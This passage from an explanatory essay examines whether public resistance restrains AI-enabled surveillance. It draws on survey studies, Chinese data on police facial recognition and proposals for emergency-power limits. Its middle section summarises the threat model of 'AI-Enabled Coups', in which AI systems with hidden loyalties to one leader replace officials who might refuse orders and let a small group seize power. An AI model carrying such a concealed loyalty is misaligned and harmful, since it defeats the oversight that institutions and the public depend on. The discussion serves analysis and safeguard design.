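Chen and Zhan conclude that resistance grows as surveillance becomes more intrusive. The increase is clear on the 4-point scale, but people disagreed more about phones than about cameras, so the difference is smaller when measured as Cohen's d, which adjusts for the spread of responses. The effect was largest for location tracking, possibly because participants had recently lived under it.

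The "resistance" in the title refers only to lower ratings in an anonymous survey. People who had read about repression still supported street cameras on average. The participants were mostly young, and some may have hidden their opinions, although the results were similar when Chen and Zhan adjusted for signs of self-censorship.

These effects are several times larger than those in the five-country experiment, and large enough to cancel the effect of an average attack. The countries and questions differ too much for a strict comparison, but it makes sense that proven abuse at home matters more than a warning from abroad. However, proof of abuse may come too late to restrain a government during a crisis. Americans learned about the bulk collection of their phone records in 2013, nearly 12 years after 9/11. A government that wants new powers in the first month of a crisis usually hasn't had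 time to misuse them, and Chen and Zhan point out that autocrats have a reason to keep later misuse secret.

### Could AI replace the people who might refuse?

Public opinion also affects a government through the people who work for it. Leaders need police officers, soldiers and officials to search homes, run prisons and break up demonstrations, and these people can refuse, resign, work slowly or talk to journalists. During the August 1991 coup attempt in Moscow, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days.

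Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this restraint. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Leaders who want to seize or keep power illegally need many people to cooperate.
2. Some of those people would refuse, and leaders who expect this often don't try.
3. AI systems could eventually do much of the work of soldiers and officials.
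4. Whoever controls those systems could make them loyal to one leader, openly or through a hidden loyalty that others would struggle to detect.
5. A small group could then seize power against the wishes of almost everyone else.

The argument concerns coups and depends on AI more capable than today's surveillance software, but a milder version applies to ordinary coercion. Suppose a city needs 1,000 officers to identify everyone at a banned demonstration, and a tenth of them would object. The mayor has to deal with 100 objectors, any of whom might go to the press. If software lets 20 officers do the same job, the mayor has to deal with only about two, who are easy to replace.

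The best data on whether AI strengthens a government against its own public come from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined records of 9,267 protests, public demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with local governments' contracts for facial recognition. When unrest in an area was one standard deviation higher, its security agencies bought about 0.2 standard deviations more facial recognition in the next quarter, and they also bought more high-resolution cameras.

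Testing whether the technology works is harder, because the places that buy it are the ones that expect unrest. Beraja and colleagues addressed this problem by using the weather. When there is unrest elsewhere in China, local weather such as thunder or rain affects whether people in a city also protest. They could therefore compare how much unrest followed when the weather favored protest in places with a lot of police AI and in places with little.

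An additional standard deviation of police AI reduced the effect of such weather by about a quarter, with a plausible range from almost nothing to about half. Facial recognition bought by banks, hospitals and schools made no clear difference, which suggests that police use mattered and not just having a modern local government. But cities didn't buy police AI at random, so other differences between them could explain part of the result.

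The findings on staff are the most relevant to the argument about cooperation. Police departments hired fewer people in the year after they bought AI, and more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This fits the idea that AI replaces some of the people a government needs, but it doesn't show that anyone had been refusing orders or that AI helped the government get around them. The departments also kept hiring and still needed people to make arrests. AI agents can now do more desk work than they could when the data end, so the demand for analysts may not last.

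The results from Beraja and colleagues suggest that public resistance may not restrain a government. Protest is one of the few ways people can show what they think in a country without free elections, but in China it led the authorities to buy more of the technology that makes protest harder. Beraja and colleagues caution, however, that AI is not the main source of China's political stability.

### How much restraint would be lost?

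One objection to Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar is that officials and soldiers were never a very dependable restraint. Police have carried out mass arrests and deportations under many governments. After an attack, officers are as frightened as everyone else, and most would probably be glad to use a new camera network against terrorists. Refusal is more likely when a leader orders them to act against ordinary citizens. AI might therefore make little difference to surveillance after an attack but a great deal to an attempted coup.

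Developers could also train AI systems to refuse illegal orders, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend. A system that did so reliably might be a better safeguard than a nervous young soldier, but it would protect the public only as long as nobody in power could retrain or replace it.

Automation also makes a government depend on new people, especially at the companies that build and run the models. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that a company can refuse to cooperate, but that a competitor may quickly take its place. A few executives are easier to pressure than thousands of officers, and the executives could even take part in an abuse of power, one of the dangers *AI-Enabled Coups* describes. A company also has much less influence once the government has its own copy of the model and the computers to run it.

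Courts and legislatures can restrain a government even when the police are willing to carry out its orders and most of the public doesn't object. A judge can protect an unpopular minority that voters would willingly put under surveillance. The French Constitutional Council stopped one extension of AI video surveillance, and the US Congress let Section 702 expire. But both acted long after the crises that had helped to justify the powers. Right after 9/11, only one senator voted against the Patriot Act.

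These institutions also need people to carry out their decisions. If a court orders the police to stop using a system, someone has to switch it off, and a government with few staff has few people who might insist on obeying the order. Legislatures could also lose some of their control over spending. Mass surveillance by human agents requires a large payroll that lawmakers have to approve every year, whereas software may cost little to run once bought.

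The argument that AI will remove human restraint is therefore plausible but largely untested. The Chinese data support the more modest claim that facial recognition makes it possible to suppress unrest at lower cost and with fewer new officers.

### Limits set before a crisis

Legislators can also set limits in calm times, so that less depends on how people react when they are afraid. The table compares some of these limits with public resistance.

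| Safeguard | What has to happen in a crisis | Main weakness for AI surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| Warrants | A judge refuses or narrows a request | Live facial recognition scans everyone before there is a suspect |
| Expiry dates | Legislators decline to renew the power | Cameras and software remain in place |
| Limits on targets | Software or auditors block other searches | The government can add new groups or offences to the list |
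| Deletion of old data | Nothing, because the data no longer exist | The police can start collecting again |
| Public resistance | Many people object in time to change the decision | Fear is high and evidence of misuse is scarce |

People seem to value such limits. For *Understanding public acceptance of data collection by intelligence services in the Netherlands* (2025), Oomens, van Wegberg and colleagues asked 1,423 Dutch people in February 2024 to rate scenarios from 1 (very unacceptable) to 7 (very acceptable). Each person read six scenarios, which varied in the threat, the number and origin of the people watched, how long the surveillance lasted, how the service got the data, the type of data and whether the service kept all of it.

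The average rating was 5.2, so most scenarios were acceptable to most people. Participants preferred that the service collect data on a few people rather than thousands, and once rather than for three months or systematically. They also gave higher ratings when it destroyed irrelevant data. Among participants' attitudes, trust in the service's competence mattered, but trust in its oversight had no clear effect once the researchers took the other attitudes into account. People who trust the overseers usually trust the service too, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

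But the type of threat had a larger effect than any of the limits. Scenarios about terrorism got the highest ratings and those about disinformation the lowest. After a terrorist attack, many people might therefore accept losing a limit they had valued. The results also show how safeguards can help a government expand surveillance, since people more readily accept a programme with strict limits than one without them.

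None of these experiments tested whether limits set early survive a crisis, so the case for them rests on history and on how the limits work. An expiry date is useful mainly because supporters of a power need a majority to keep it, so the power lapses if politicians can't agree, instead of continuing until opponents win a majority to end it. The vote also comes later, when people may be less afraid and know more about how officials have used the power. An expiry date doesn't prevent the initial expansion, and legislators can keep renewing a temporary power until they make it permanent, as the French parliament did.

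Warrants and limits on targets can work from the first day, and a judge can turn down a request without any public protest. For live facial recognition, though, a warrant can restrict only the watchlist and later searches of the recordings. Limits built into the software may be harder to ignore than written rules if the police can't change the settings on their own. Dutch law generally gives the intelligence services permission for three months at a time, after which they have to apply again.

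A legislature can usually repeal any of these limits in a crisis. The Patriot Act became law less than seven weeks after the September 11 attacks. Constitutional rules are harder to change, but Posner and Vermeule, who oppose the ratchet argument, would object that people who write rules in advance can't foresee what an emergency will require.

The law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed a compromise in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). A simple majority of the legislature could approve emergency powers for about two months, but each renewal would need a larger majority, first 60%, then 70%, then 80%. The government could act quickly at first, and a minority of legislators could later block renewal even if most voters were still afraid. For coercive AI, the rule would also have to cover the contracts, cameras and stored data, or the police could still have a working system after their legal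 power to use it ended.
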